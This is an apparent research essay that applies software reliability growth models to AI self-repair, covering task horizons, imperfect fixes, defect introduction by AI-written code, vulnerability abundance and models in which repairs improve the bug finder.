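Brady and colleagues say that Adams misread his own table and that its figures support their formula. Each group's waiting time is about 3.2 times the next group's, so the formula predicts the same number of defects in every group. This is nearly true of the rarest defects, where the shares are 28 and 33 percent. Among the frequent defects, each group has about two and a half times as many as the next more frequent group. Brady and colleagues acknowledge this steeper pattern. Where it holds, the failure rate falls more slowly than k/t, and by their description,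 each halving of the failure rate would multiply the total effort by about four instead of two.

A later test used bug bounties, in which companies pay outsiders to report security flaws. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) studied 35 public programmes on the HackerOne platform. The rate of discovery fell roughly as 1/t^0.4 after launch, so it halved each time a programme's age grew almost sixfold, whereas the formula predicts halving each time the age doubles. This is a weak test of the formula, because t was calendar time and many researchers moved to newer programmes. It does support another of Brady and colleagues' ideas, that each tester brings different skills and tries different inputs. Individual researchers could expect to find only a limited number of bugs in any one programme, but programmes with more researchers found disproportionately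 more. Brady and colleagues had noticed the same thing in their own work, where the next tester often found important bugs quite quickly in a program that one team had tested to the point of diminishing returns.

### Why small cuts in error can buy long tasks

Measuring a repair's value by the number of failures it prevents, as we have so far, can understate the value of late repairs to a system that has to complete many steps in a row. If the system makes an error on a fraction ε of its steps and any error ruins the task, it completes n steps with probability (1 − ε)^n. Its *50% horizon*, the length of task it completes half the time, is about 0.69/ε steps. Cutting the error rate from 1 percent to 0.1 percent raises the horizon from 69 steps to 693, but it raises the score on a test of single steps only from 99 to 99.9 percent.

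Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, used this formula to argue that short tests make AI progress look slower than it is. The horizon of AI agents on software tasks, measured by how long the tasks take people, had been doubling about every seven months. Each doubling requires only halving the error rate, so accuracy could go from 99 to 99.5 to 99.75 percent, with each gain half the size of the last.

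They also tested how well language models carry out a long series of trivial steps. Each model got a list that paired five-letter words with numbers. On each turn, it was given one word and had to return the running total. All but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. Yet even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half its runs. A constant error rate would have to be nearly 5 percent per turn to produce that result, which is higher than the rate on the first turn, so errors must have become more common as the task went on.

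Part of the cause was the models' own mistakes. Sinha and colleagues replaced the earlier answers in the conversation with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors. The more errors these answers contained, the more the model made at turn 100. Making models larger did not remove this effect, but letting them reason before answering did. In a separate test of how many steps a model could carry out in a single turn, GPT-5 completed more than 2,100 and the next best, Claude 4 Sonnet, completed 432. If their error rates were constant, they would be about 0.03 and 0.16 percent per step, a difference that a short test would hardly detect.

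### Does the formula hold for real tasks?

The formula assumes that each step has the same chance of error and that the system cannot recover. Toby Ord found in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that a constant chance of failure for each minute a human would need to do the task explained the results on a set of software tasks fairly well. If the chance is constant, halving it doubles the horizon at any success rate, such as 50 or 99 percent.

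*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) reports that Ord has since changed his mind and now thinks the chance of failure falls as a task goes on. Later analyses fitted the success rate with a curve of the form e^(−(t/s)^κ), where t is the length of the task and s sets the time scale. If κ is 1, the chance of failure is constant, and if κ is lower, the chance falls with time. Estimates of κ for leading models were between 0.6 and 0.9. At those values, repairs that halved the chance of failure throughout a task would multiply the horizon by between 2.2 and 3.2, rather than by 2 as they would if the chance were constant.

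But the same curve could come from a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant chance of failure. Agents fail the hard tasks early, so a growing share of the tasks still under way are easy. In that case, halving the chance of failure on every task would only double the horizon. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* argues that success rates across a set of tasks can't distinguish between these explanations.

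Other evidence suggests that long tasks are harder than the formula implies. *Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) compares actual results with the formula as a baseline. An agent that makes each of four repairs with 80 percent success should complete all four 41 percent of the time. If it completes all four only 10 percent of the time, something besides accumulated ordinary errors has gone wrong.

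Peng and colleagues cite ChainSWE, a test in which coding agents fix a series of bugs in the same program. Agents fixed 58.9 percent of the bugs when they started each one from a correct version of the code, but 36.5 percent when they had to build on their own earlier changes. In the main version of the test, nearly half of the later failures were on bugs that the same agents could fix when starting from correct code. A self-repairing AI is in a similar position, since it also has to build on its earlier repairs. SWE-Milestone, which tests larger changes, shows a similar gap. Agents scored around 80 percent or higher when they made each change from a clean start, and at best 38 percent when they had to continue from their own work. Peng and colleagues warn that the SWE-Milestone scores do not yet test the formula, because nobody has combined the scores for separate changes into a prediction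 for the whole series.

The decline persists in more capable models. In *ExeWorldBench* (2026), models write code for simulated 3D worlds in which one event must physically cause the next. On one task, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 (in the Claude Code tool) both fell to about a fifth of their short-task scores at 13 steps. GPT-6 Astra's score fell much less when it worked in the Codex tool, so the decline depends on the software around a model as well as on the model.

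*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of the field, concludes that treating errors as independent is a useful starting assumption but not an established law. It finds that long runs tend either to go well or to go badly wrong, and researchers cannot yet reliably predict which. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty. If the system can recover from such failures, they slow the task but need not ruin the result, so a repair saves time more than it extends what the system can do.

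### How task length grows with effort

Suppose a system's errors all come from removable defects, and its error rate per step falls as k/t, where t is the number of steps of testing. Combining the two formulas then gives a 50% horizon of about 0.69t/k steps. If k is 100, the horizon is 69 steps after 10,000 steps of testing and 693 after 100,000. Every additional 1,000 steps of testing add about 7 steps to the horizon, no matter how much testing came before, so returns measured by the horizon are constant.

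In the same search, each doubling of the horizon takes 69 repairs, so the horizon grows exponentially with the number of repairs. A chart of the horizon against repairs would therefore suggest runaway growth, even though the horizon rises in a straight line when plotted against hours of testing.

How fast the horizon grows therefore depends on how fast the error rate falls. If the error rate falls as 1/√t, as in Duane's model with β at 0.5, the horizon grows only with the square root of effort, and returns diminish. If all defects are equally easy to find, as Goel and Okumoto assumed, the error rate falls exponentially and the horizon grows exponentially. For a program with N defects, Bishop and Bloomfield's limit implies a horizon of at least about 1.9t/N steps, provided their assumptions hold. In the long run, the horizon then grows at least in proportion to effort.

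A horizon ten times as long may not be worth ten times as much. Sinha and colleagues point out that people are often paid for their time, which suggests that value rises with the length of the task. This seems reasonable for a job that is worthless until it is finished, but less convincing for one that can be divided into short pieces and checked along the way. *LEAD* (2026) found that breaking long reasoning problems into isolated steps improved reliability more than just shortening the text a model had to read. A system with a short horizon could therefore divide some long tasks this way and complete them without further repairs.

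### Repairs that remove many defects at once

In the models discussed so far, each repair removes one defect. Some changes make a whole kind of defect impossible, including examples that nobody has found. Such a change removes a defect that causes a failure once in 5,000 years as easily as one that causes failures often.

Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes a single change to the Firefox browser that blocked many attempted attacks. Firefox handles web pages in a sandbox, a process with few permissions, so that an attacker who takes it over can't control the rest of the browser. Much of Firefox is itself written in JavaScript, whose objects take some of their behaviour from shared templates called prototypes. Security researchers had found several ways to escape the sandbox by altering prototypes in the more powerful parent process. Instead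 of fixing these one by one, Mozilla's engineers froze the prototypes by default, so that code could no longer alter them. When they later used AI models to search Firefox for bugs, they found many attempts at this kind of escape in the logs, which the freeze had blocked. The change therefore stopped attacks that the engineers had not planned for individually, though the number of attempts is not a count of the defects it removed, since a model can try the same dead end repeatedly.

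The value of such a change can grow as testing continues. Suppose a program's failure rate after t hours of testing is k/t, and the change removes half the defects at every detection rate. The failure rate halves immediately, whereas halving it through further testing would take as many hours as the program has already been tested. The change therefore saves 1,000 hours of testing if it is made after 1,000 hours, and 100,000 if it is made after 100,000. But one such change doesn't necessarily make the next easier to find, and a program may have only a few kinds of defect common enough to be worth removing this way.

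One of the best-known candidates is a memory-safe language such as Rust, whose compiler prevents most mistakes in which a program reads or writes the wrong part of memory. curl is written in C, which lacks this protection. Stenberg estimates that 14 of the 81 vulnerabilities the curl project had confirmed in 2026 by late November, or 17 percent, would most likely not have occurred in a memory-safe language. If those 14 cause trouble about as often as curl's typical defects, avoiding them would be worth about as much as 21 percent more testing.

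Stenberg opposes rewriting curl, so he has an interest in a low estimate, but he also describes the expense and drawbacks of a rewrite. In 2026 other developers used AI to produce versions in Rust, and one of them reported spending $8,600 over about three weeks. During that time, curl's own developers fixed over 200 bugs, and the new version had none of those fixes. A rewrite may also introduce other kinds of mistakes, which its users would then have to find.

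Careful design can prevent defects before testing begins. Cobb and Mills report that programmers who checked their code by logical argument left 2 to 5 faults per thousand lines for later stages, while those who debugged each part by running it left 10 to 30. In Bishop and Bloomfield's formula, starting with a fifth as many defects lowers the limit as much as testing for five times as long.

### The ceiling set by the design

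Cobb and Mills also mention the IBM Wheelwriter, an electronic typewriter whose 63,000 lines of software were developed using some of the same methods. After more than six years and millions of users, nobody had reported a software failure. As far as anyone could tell, the software had no defects left that mattered, and more debugging could not have given the typewriter new functions, such as checking spelling or sending a letter by email.

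Removing defects can improve a system only up to the limit set by its design. Hardware engineers make a similar distinction when they run new equipment for a while to weed out early failures, which makes the units they deliver more reliable without changing the reliability of the design.

A longer horizon is subject to the same limit. A system that made no errors could carry out any number of steps, but only steps of a kind it can already perform. Sinha and colleagues, for example, told the models in their experiment which numbers to add. A model that never made a mistake would have kept the total correct forever without getting better at deciding what to add. Giving a system a new ability or a better method requires changing its design, and AI systems have begun to do some of that work themselves.

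The boundary between repairing a fault and adding a new ability is less clear for a trained network, because no document specifies everything it should be able to do. Suppose a model keeps making mistakes in long division, and its developers train it on more examples. They may have repaired a skill it already had or taught it a new method. If it can then solve problems that no earlier version could solve on any attempt, the training did more than repair a fault.

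## Whether the stock of defects ever runs out

In most of the models so far, every repair removes its defect without adding another and nobody writes new code, so the stock of defects can only shrink. In practice, some repairs fail or break something else, and most programs keep changing. The stock then shrinks only while developers remove defects faster than they add them, and a team that keeps finding defects may just be keeping up with the ones it adds.

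### When repairs add defects

An *imperfect repair* fails to remove its defect or adds a new one. Suppose a program starts with a defects, and each repair removes its defect but adds p new ones on average. Repairing the original defects creates ap more, repairing those creates ap², and so on. The total number of repairs is

a + ap + ap² + ... = a/(1 − p)

If a program starts with 100 defects and each repair introduces an average of p new ones, the programmers need about 105 repairs when p is 0.05, 125 when it is 0.2, 200 when it is 0.5 and 1,000 when it is 0.9. When p is 1, the average repair adds as many defects as it removes, so the expected number of repairs has no limit. When p is above 1, the number of defects tends to grow as the programmers make more repairs.

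*New Failure Rate Model for Iterative Software Development Life Cycle Process* (2019) extends the Jelinski–Moranda model to cover repairs that leave the defect in place. Each repair has one probability of removing its defect and another of adding a new one, and the stock falls on average by the difference. If 90 percent of repairs work and 20 percent add a defect, each attempt lowers the stock by 0.7 on average, and clearing 100 defects takes about 143 attempts.

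Moderate values of p therefore only make debugging take longer. But repairs can make a program less reliable long before p reaches 1, because some defects cause failures much more often than others. By Adams's figures for IBM, the average defect caused a given customer one failure in about 120 years, while each defect in the rarest third caused one in 5,000 years. If repairing one of those rare defects has more than about a 2.4 percent chance of adding an average defect, the repair can be expected to cause more failures than it prevents. For defects that cause a failure every 1,580 years, the break-even point is about 7.5 percent. Most of the defects belonged to these two groups. The calculation assumes that new defects resemble the ones already in the product, but it helps explain why Adams advised customers not to install every fix in advance.

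### How often fixes go wrong

Capers Jones, a specialist in software measurement, estimated that about 7 percent of repairs add a new defect, and over 20 percent in some very complex, badly structured applications (quoted in the blog post *Incorrect bug fixes*, 2011). *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?* (Yin, Yuan and colleagues, 2011) examined fixes to Linux, two other open-source operating systems and a commercial one. At least 14.8 to 24.4 percent of the sampled fixes for bugs found after release were incorrect and affected users. Fixes for concurrency bugs, which depend on the timing of simultaneous operations, were incorrect most often, at 39 percent. If every incorrect fix left exactly one defect behind, a rate of 24.4 percent would raise the number of repairs by about a third. Human programmers have therefore stayed well below p = 1, even on difficult code.

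AI systems get far more of their first attempts wrong. Al-Maamari (2026), in *Why LLMs Fail*, tested 319 AI-written patches for 64 known security flaws in Java programs. Only 24.8 percent fixed the flaw and kept the program working, while 51.4 percent did neither. But a patch that fails its tests need not reach users, and people reject many others. In one collection of open-source projects, developers rejected 46.41 percent of the fixes that four AI agents wrote or helped write, according to *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026). Only the bad repairs that get past these checks add to the stock of defects.

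*Securing AI-Generated Code* (Surikov, 2026) comes closest to measuring p for AI repairs. Four Claude models wrote short Python programs and then rewrote them to remove security weaknesses, while two scanning tools counted warnings about suspicious patterns before and after. Between 15 and 22 percent of the rewrites, depending on the model and setup, introduced at least one new warning. The average number of warnings per program still fell, from 1.34 to 0.78 when the model received only an AI reviewer's comments, and to about 0.58 when it also received the scanners' results. In total, the models added roughly one warning for every three they removed in the first setup and one for every four in the second. If warnings were defects, p would be between 0.26 and 0.34, and clearing them all would take a third to a half more repairs than if repairs never added defects. However, many warnings are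 harmless, and each rewrite replaced a whole file, which gives more room for new mistakes than a small patch.

Tests of AI repair also have flaws. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) checked five benchmarks for nine possible sources of error, and none dealt with all nine. Some, for example, didn't fully clean the project's edit history, where an agent might find the official fix.

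The formula also treats p as constant, but p may change. *SWE-CI* (2026) had 20 models maintain programs over many rounds and recorded regressions, which are changes that broke working code. For 12 of the models, regressions became more frequent in later rounds. The paper suggests that the models finished the easy work first and then resorted to trial and error, making smaller changes that broke things more often but did less damage each time. If p rises as the remaining defects get harder, debugging can stall with many defects left, even if the early repairs went well.

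Bad repairs also make later repairs harder. Agents in ChainSWE, in the previous section, did worse when they built on their own changes, but that test could not separate the difficulty of later tasks from the state of the code. Pan, Zhang and colleagues separated the two in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) by giving agents each later task twice, once starting from the original developers' code and once from the agents' own. Agents solved 5.6 percentage points fewer tasks when starting from their own code. Two-thirds of those starting versions already failed tests from earlier tasks, and in one case an agent reused its own faulty logic. The disadvantage disappeared when the inherited code passed all the earlier tests and had not already solved the next task, so it came from defects the agents had left behind.

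### Defects that arrive with new code

Even perfect repairs cannot empty the stock if programmers keep adding code. Faghani (2026), in *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, describes the stock of undiscovered security flaws, U, with the equation

dU/dt = η − d − χ

Here η is the rate at which new code and other changes introduce flaws, d is the rate at which finders discover them, and χ is the rate at which redesign removes flaws that nobody has found, as when Mozilla froze Firefox's prototypes. Faghani assumes that discovery is proportional to the stock of flaws, so a finder that works k times as fast discovers k times as many flaws while the stock stays the same.

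Suppose a program has 1,000 undiscovered defects, programmers add 10 a month, and the finder discovers 1 percent of the stock each month. The finder then discovers defects as fast as programmers add them, so the stock stays at 1,000. Now suppose the company buys an AI tool that searches ten times as fast.

| Months with the new tool | Defects found per month | Found since the change | Undiscovered stock |
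|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 12 | 37 | 749 | 371 |
| 24 | 18 | 1,058 | 182 |
| 48 | 11 | 1,373 | 107 |

The rate of discovery jumps tenfold and then falls almost back to its old level, although the tool is no slower. In the first year, most of the finds are old defects. By the fourth year, nearly all are recent ones, because the tool can't keep finding more defects than the programmers add. The lasting benefit is a stock of defects about a tenth as large. An older formula by Yamada, which AL-Saati lists among the models of imperfect debugging, gives the same pattern, in which the total number of finds rises steeply at first and then at a steady rate.

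The rate of introduction sets this floor, so the company can report more repairs even as the program gets worse. If the programmers start adding 20 defects a month, the tool will eventually find 20 a month, and the stock will double. If they still add 10 a month but each repair adds another 0.2, discovery settles at η/(1 − p), or 12.5 a month, and the stock also grows. Redesign can instead reduce repairs while improving the program. If it removes 4 undiscovered defects a month, the tool finds only 6.

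Faghani's equation treats all flaws as equally easy to find, which the evidence from earlier sections contradicts. Suppose one in ten new defects is so hard to find that the tool would take a century on average. The tool keeps up with the other nine, but the hard defects pile up at about one a month for decades, so the stock grows even though the discovery rate stays steady.

### When finding outpaces fixing

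Finding a defect does not improve a program until someone repairs it, and in a self-improving AI it does not improve the next search until then either. Faghani models repairs as a queue with a fixed capacity. If the company in the example can make 40 repairs a month, the new tool at first finds defects faster than the company can repair them. The backlog grows for 11 months to about 270 defects and takes until month 28 to clear. With only 8 repairs a month, the backlog would never clear, because even the long-run flow of 10 defects a month is more than the company could repair.

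Overload also makes the repairs less useful. In Faghani's model, a team that receives more reports than it can sort gets worse at choosing between them, so dangerous flaws wait behind trivial ones. Doubling repair capacity cut the backlog in simulated networks of 260 systems, but Faghani did not calibrate the parameters to any real organisation, so the simulation doesn't predict how large a real backlog would be.

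Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, reach a similar conclusion by looking at costs. Before a security fix reaches users, someone has to find a possible flaw, confirm it, prepare a repair, review it and release it. If finding possible flaws accounts for a tenth of the total cost, a tool that finds them for free makes the fix only 10 percent cheaper. Confirming reports remains a real expense even with AI's help. *Copilot or Culprit?* (2026) studied 120,918 bug reports and found that maintainers rejected 23.5 percent of AI-generated demonstrations of a bug, compared with 5.1 percent of other demonstrations.

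An AI that writes its own repairs can raise its repair capacity as well as the rate at which it finds defects, but only if the quality of the repairs holds up. A team that makes 40 repairs a month with p at 0.1 removes a net 36 defects. If it doubles its speed by checking less carefully and p rises to 0.6, it removes a net 32.

### How reliable is code written by AI agents?

New code adds defects in proportion to its size and its defect rate. AI agents have greatly increased the amount of code programmers can produce. The evidence on whether that code has a higher defect rate is mixed.

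Shafique, Miller and Heymann (2026), in *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs*, had Claude Code, running Opus 4.8, write new versions of ten standard Linux programs from their manuals. They then used fuzz testing, which feeds a program many random or altered inputs and watches for crashes and hangs. The established human-written versions had 19 distinct failures, and the AI versions had 5. Three of the five came from older libraries that the AI versions used. The fourth was a calculator working through an enormous power, which the human-written version also did, and the fifth was an inefficient algorithm that became very slow on large files.

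This is a strong result for the AI, since programmers have used and maintained the human versions for years. But fuzz testing does not detect missing features, and leaving a feature out can even prevent a crash. The AI's version of the dash command shell, for instance, avoided one crash by rejecting an unusual construction that the original tried to process. The AI's version of make, a tool that assembles large programs from their source code, passed all the tests the agents had written and more than 20 rounds of AI review, yet at first it could build little beyond a simple C program. It worked properly only after Shafique and colleagues tried it on the Linux kernel and 17 other packages and spent about another week on repairs. Repairs also broke features that had worked, and some fixes for security problems created new ones. The low failure count was measured on the finished programs, after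 people and agents had removed many defects.

Agents correct some mistakes before anyone else sees them. *Between the Commits* (2026) examined a program written entirely by AI and found that 15 of 105 pieces of coding work contained errors that the AI fixed before saving the change to the project's history. Only four of these errors were in the program itself. The rest were mistakes in its tests or failures to update them. Comparisons based on project histories miss errors like these, whether humans or AI made them.

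Most of the other evidence comes from pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared programs. Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, studied changes accepted in the first half of 2025. Within 30 days, 3.68 percent of the agents' changes needed a fix that the researchers could verify, compared with 2.34 percent of the human ones. Within the same projects, the odds of needing such a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' changes. Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, used the same collection of pull requests and found that developers undid 11.5 percent of human changes within 90 days, compared with 14.5 percent of those by the agent Devin and 6.1 percent of those by OpenAI's Codex. None of the five agents studied wrote changes that needed more follow-up work per line than people's did.

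Codex had the highest rate of follow-up fixes among the agents in Takerngsaksiri's study but the lowest rate of changes later undone in Kraishan's. Developers may have thought its changes worth correcting rather than discarding, or people may have given it easier tasks. Neither measure includes defects that nobody has noticed.

Larger surveys are more favourable to agents. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) traced bugs to the changes that caused them and found that agents' pull requests were slightly less likely than human ones to contain such a change. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), a census of 180 million code repositories, found that bug fixes followed AI-written changes to the same file less often than chance would predict. Both identify bug fixes by words such as "fix" in developers' notes, a crude method. Together, the studies make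 it unlikely that accepted agent changes were several times as faulty as human ones. But a team that uses agents to write three times as much code will still add about three times as many defects if each line is as faulty as before.

Some AI-written code may work but be awkward to maintain. Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, ran automatic checks on about 302,600 AI-written changes and found 484,366 problems. Of these, 89.3 percent were "code smells", patterns that make code harder to read or change without making it wrong. The latest versions of the programs still contained 22.7 percent of the tracked problems. Human code has smells too, so these numbers don't show that AI code is worse. Coppola, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt*, plan a direct comparison in which agents redo fixes that people made before 2021.

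### Are defects sparse or practically unlimited?

The security expert Dan Geer asked whether vulnerabilities, meaning defects that an attacker can exploit, are sparse or dense. If they are sparse, each repair noticeably reduces the danger. If they are dense, he wrote, fixing one more is "essentially irrelevant to security". Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos (2026), in *Vulnerability Abundance*, recount the debate, to which Bruce Schneier contributed a 2015 blog post called *How Many Vulnerabilities?*

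The early evidence was mixed. Ozment and Schechter found that reports of old vulnerabilities in the OpenBSD operating system declined over time. Eric Rescorla found that vulnerabilities in two web servers, Apache and IIS, were discovered at a roughly steady rate, and he doubted that fixing them improved security much. But a steady rate does not imply a vast stock of defects, since in the example with the new tool, the discovery rate also levels off once the old defects are mostly gone, with about 100 left.

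Whether bugs are too dense to deplete also depends on how fast the defender can find them. In Anderson's imaginary program with a million bugs, a defender who searches for a million hours removes only one in a thousand. With a tool that searches a thousand times as fast, the defender would remove 63 percent in the same time. An attacker with the same tool would also find a first bug in about an hour instead of a thousand, so the defender gains most by searching before release.

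Jonathan Spring and Phyllis Illari argued in 2023 that undiscovered vulnerabilities are "essentially unlimited in practice". Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos say that their argument draws on the theory of computation, including Rice's theorem. Under this theorem, no single procedure can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have it or none do. No tool can therefore determine correctly, for every program, whether it is free of vulnerabilities. This is a good reason to distrust claims that a search has found every defect, but it doesn't show how many remain. A program can have none even if no general method could confirm it, and engineers can sometimes prove that a particular program lacks certain kinds of defect.

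Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos try to settle the matter by building an example. Their 622-line C program, the Vulnerability Factory, starts with 11 deliberate vulnerabilities. Every time it runs, it writes and loads a new module with five more, so after k runs it has

11 + 5k

vulnerabilities. Since k has no upper limit, neither does the total. Each module uses slightly different numbers, such as the size of a memory buffer, so an attack on one needs changes before it works on another.

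The paper answers several possible objections. One is that all the buffer errors are really one error, copied many times. The paper replies that the official rules for numbering vulnerabilities count separate components separately, and that a programmer can fix one module without touching the rest. To the objection that the flaws were found in a machine built to produce them, it replies that the proof concerns only whether such a program can exist, however its flaws came about. To the objection that the program has only 11 vulnerabilities before it runs, it replies that a program able to write and run new code contains whatever that code contains.

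The proof holds on their definitions, but little follows from it about ordinary programs. After any number of runs, the stock of vulnerabilities is finite, and it grows only because the factory keeps adding code. In Faghani's terms, the factory is a program with η at five per run and no repairs. A programmer could stop all new vulnerabilities by correcting the five templates, though the old modules would still need repair. An ordinary program that does not write code has a fixed text, so it has only a finite number of places to repair, even if endless inputs trigger the same mistake. Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos accept that it may be possible to find and patch every vulnerability in a particular well-engineered program.

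Reliability models that assume infinitely many defects do not settle the question either. *A Software Reliability Model Based on a Geometric Sequence of Failure Rates* (2016) justifies the assumption by pointing out that repairs can fail or add new faults. Repairs could then continue forever even if the program never contained more than a few hundred defects at once.

An AI that keeps writing its own code does resemble the factory. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) found that AI-written code tends to repeat simple mistakes many times, whereas human code has more of the problems typical of old, much-altered programs. If a model often omits the check on an input's length, repairing each program it writes doesn't change that tendency, and the mistake keeps appearing in new code. Training the model to include the check would be like correcting the factory's templates, because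 it would lower the rate of new defects in everything the model writes afterwards.

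## When each repair improves the finder

Training an AI to check the length of its inputs lowers the number of defects it writes. Other repairs could improve the search itself, as the runaway argument requires. Discovery then accelerates if the finder improves faster than the remaining defects get harder to find. The three models below each add feedback to a standard reliability model to work out how large the improvements must be. These models are newly derived, not taken from published work, and their numbers are illustrative.

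### A fixed stock of defects

In Goel and Okumoto's model, a program has a defects, all equally easy to find, each with detection rate b. Suppose every repair adds a fraction γ of the finder's original ability. After n repairs, the finder works 1 + γn times as fast as it did at the start, a − n defects remain, and the discovery rate is

dn/dt = b(1 + γn)(a − n)

The table shows a search with a = 100, b = 0.01 per hour and γ = 0.05. The last column shows how long the same search would take if repairs did not improve the finder.

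| Defects found | Finder's ability | Finds per hour | Hours so far | Hours without feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 2 | 1.6 | 15 | 22 |
| 40 | 3 | 1.8 | 27 | 51 |
| 60 | 4 | 1.6 | 38 | 92 |
| 80 | 5 | 1.0 | 54 | 161 |
| 90 | 5.5 | 0.55 | 67 | 230 |
| 99 | 5.95 | 0.06 | 106 | 461 |

Discovery accelerates for the first 40 finds and then slows because fewer defects remain, even though the finder keeps improving. At the 90th find, the finder is five and a half times as good as at the start, but only ten defects are left. Repairing all 100 defects would make it six times as good, which is the most it can improve. Feedback makes this search much shorter, but returns still diminish by the end.

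The next repair raises the finder's ability by γ and removes one defect from the stock. Discovery speeds up as long as γ(a − n) is greater than 1 + γn. At the start this requires γa > 1, which means that repairing the entire stock would have to more than double the finder's ability. The discovery rate peaks at n = (a − 1/γ)/2, which is always less than half the stock. If each repair added as much ability as the finder started with (γ = 1), the discovery rate would rise to about 25 times its starting value just before the 50th find, then fall.

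*An Executable Audit of Software Reliability Growth Models* (Huynh, 2026) gives a more general rule that applies whatever makes the finder improve. If b is the detection rate of each remaining defect and b′ is how fast that rate is rising, discovery accelerates only while b′ > b². Dividing both sides by b gives b′/b > b, so a finder that finds 1 percent of the remaining defects per hour must improve by more than 1 percent per hour for discovery to accelerate. As the finder gets better, it uses up the remaining defects faster, so it has to improve faster still. Just to keep finding one defect an hour in the example above, the finder would need twice its original ability by hour 50 and a hundred times by hour 99, and by hour 100 no defects would be left.

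The condition is much harder to meet when some defects are easier to find than others. Suppose defect i has detection rate λi. On average, the first find removes Σλi²/Σλi from the discovery rate, while the repair adds γΣλi, so discovery accelerates at first only if

γ > Σλi² / (Σλi)²

If the 1,110 defects in the earlier example were equally easy to find, each repair would need to add only 0.09 percent of the finder's original ability to keep discovery at its starting rate. With their actual mix of rates, each repair would need to add about 8 percent at first, because the first few finds are mostly the easy defects, which account for most of the discovery rate. After the easy and middle defects are gone, each repair would need to add about 100 percent.

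### Accelerating curves in real test records

Solving the fixed-stock equation gives the number of defects found by time t:

n = a(1 − e^(−Bt)) / (1 + γa·e^(−Bt)), where B = b(1 + γa)

Reliability engineers have used this formula since the 1980s, though they derived it differently. Ohba (1984), in *Inflection S-Shaped Software Reliability Growth Model*, assumed that testers cannot detect some defects until programmers have removed others. A crash on a program's login page, for example, hides every defect on the pages behind it. The total found then follows an S-shaped curve, which steepens at first and later flattens. In Ohba's version, γa equals the share of defects hidden at the start divided by the share that testers can already detect. Discovery therefore accelerates only if more than half the defects start out hidden.

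*S-Shaped Reliability Growth Modeling for Software Error Detection* (Yamada, Ohba and Osaki, 1983) had already proposed another S-shaped curve, in which the number of defects found by time t is a(1 − (1 + bt)e^(−bt)). With a = 100 defects and b = 0.1 per day, the discovery rate starts at zero, peaks at 3.7 defects a day on day 10, and then declines. *The Use of Cuckoo Search in Estimating the Parameters* (2013) attributes the rise to the project team's growing experience, while *Software Testing Models Against Information Security Requirements* (2013) attributes it to the time testers first spend studying the software. If either explanation is right, the discovery rate rises because the finder is improving.

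But Yim describes the same curve as detection followed by isolation, the work of tracing a failure to its cause. *Three-Stage Adjusted Regression Forecasting (TSARF) for Software Defect Prediction* (2024) mentions late reporting and defects that hide others. These delays can produce the curve even if no one learns anything. If testers hit each defect at a constant rate b, and programmers then trace each failure at the same rate, the number of traced defects follows Yamada's formula exactly. You can't tell from a record of finds alone whether the tester is improving or the reporting process is slow.

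A third possible cause is a rise in effort during testing. *Non Homogeneous Poisson Process Model based Optimal Modular Software Testing* (2009) notes that S-shaped curves generally appear when engineers measure calendar time instead of execution time.

Huang, Lin and colleagues, in *Software Reliability Growth Models Incorporating Fault Dependency with Various Debugging Time Lags*, tried to estimate how many defects depend on others. They divided defects into leading ones, which testers can find from the start, and dependent ones, which programmers can remove only after the leading ones. For a database program of about 1.3 million lines, in which testers found 328 defects over 19 weeks, their best estimate was 72 percent leading and 28 percent dependent. This estimate is very uncertain, because the prediction error hardly changed when they fixed the leading share at values from 20 to 90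 percent. Goel and Okumoto's model, which has no hidden defects and no acceleration, fitted the past data better than their model did with a leading share of 72 percent.

The second project was a system for monitoring the water level in a nuclear reactor. Using Ohba's model, Huang and colleagues estimated that testers could detect 59.8 percent of the defects from the start, and they called the curve slightly S-shaped. But that share implies a γa of about 0.67, too low for any acceleration. By Ohba's formula, discovery slowed from the beginning, though less steeply than it would have without the hidden defects. The curve's odd shape may also have another cause. Testers found 75 defects in two weeks, none in the next five and 25 in the week after that, which looks more like an interruption in testing than gradual learning.

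Huynh shows that an accelerating curve can easily mislead, using an IBM record of 46 failures over 21 days. In a model fitted to the first 14 days, discovery accelerates throughout, but when the same curve is extended to 21 days, it starts to slow midway through day 15. Huynh also tested a statistical procedure for estimating the true shape of a search. In 200 difficult, borderline simulated records, it gave a definite number of turning points only 22 times, and 11 of those answers were wrong.

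A steadily improving finder also doesn't always produce a simple S-shaped curve. In one of Huynh's constructed examples, the detection rate rises throughout, yet discovery slows for the first 0.4 days, accelerates until day 4.2 and then slows again. The S-shaped models show that an accelerating phase is compatible with ordinary reliability theory, but the project records are weak evidence that the repairs themselves made anyone better at finding bugs.

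Finding one defect can directly help a programmer find similar ones. Kapur and Garg (1992), in *A software reliability growth model for an error-removal phenomenon*, modelled testing in which the discovery of one defect leads to others that have not yet caused a failure. A programmer who finds a missing length check, for example, might search the code for the same mistake and find twelve more. An AI could do this very quickly, but the gain ends once it has found every copy of the mistake, unless it has also learned something that helps it find other kinds.

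### When the supply of defects never runs out

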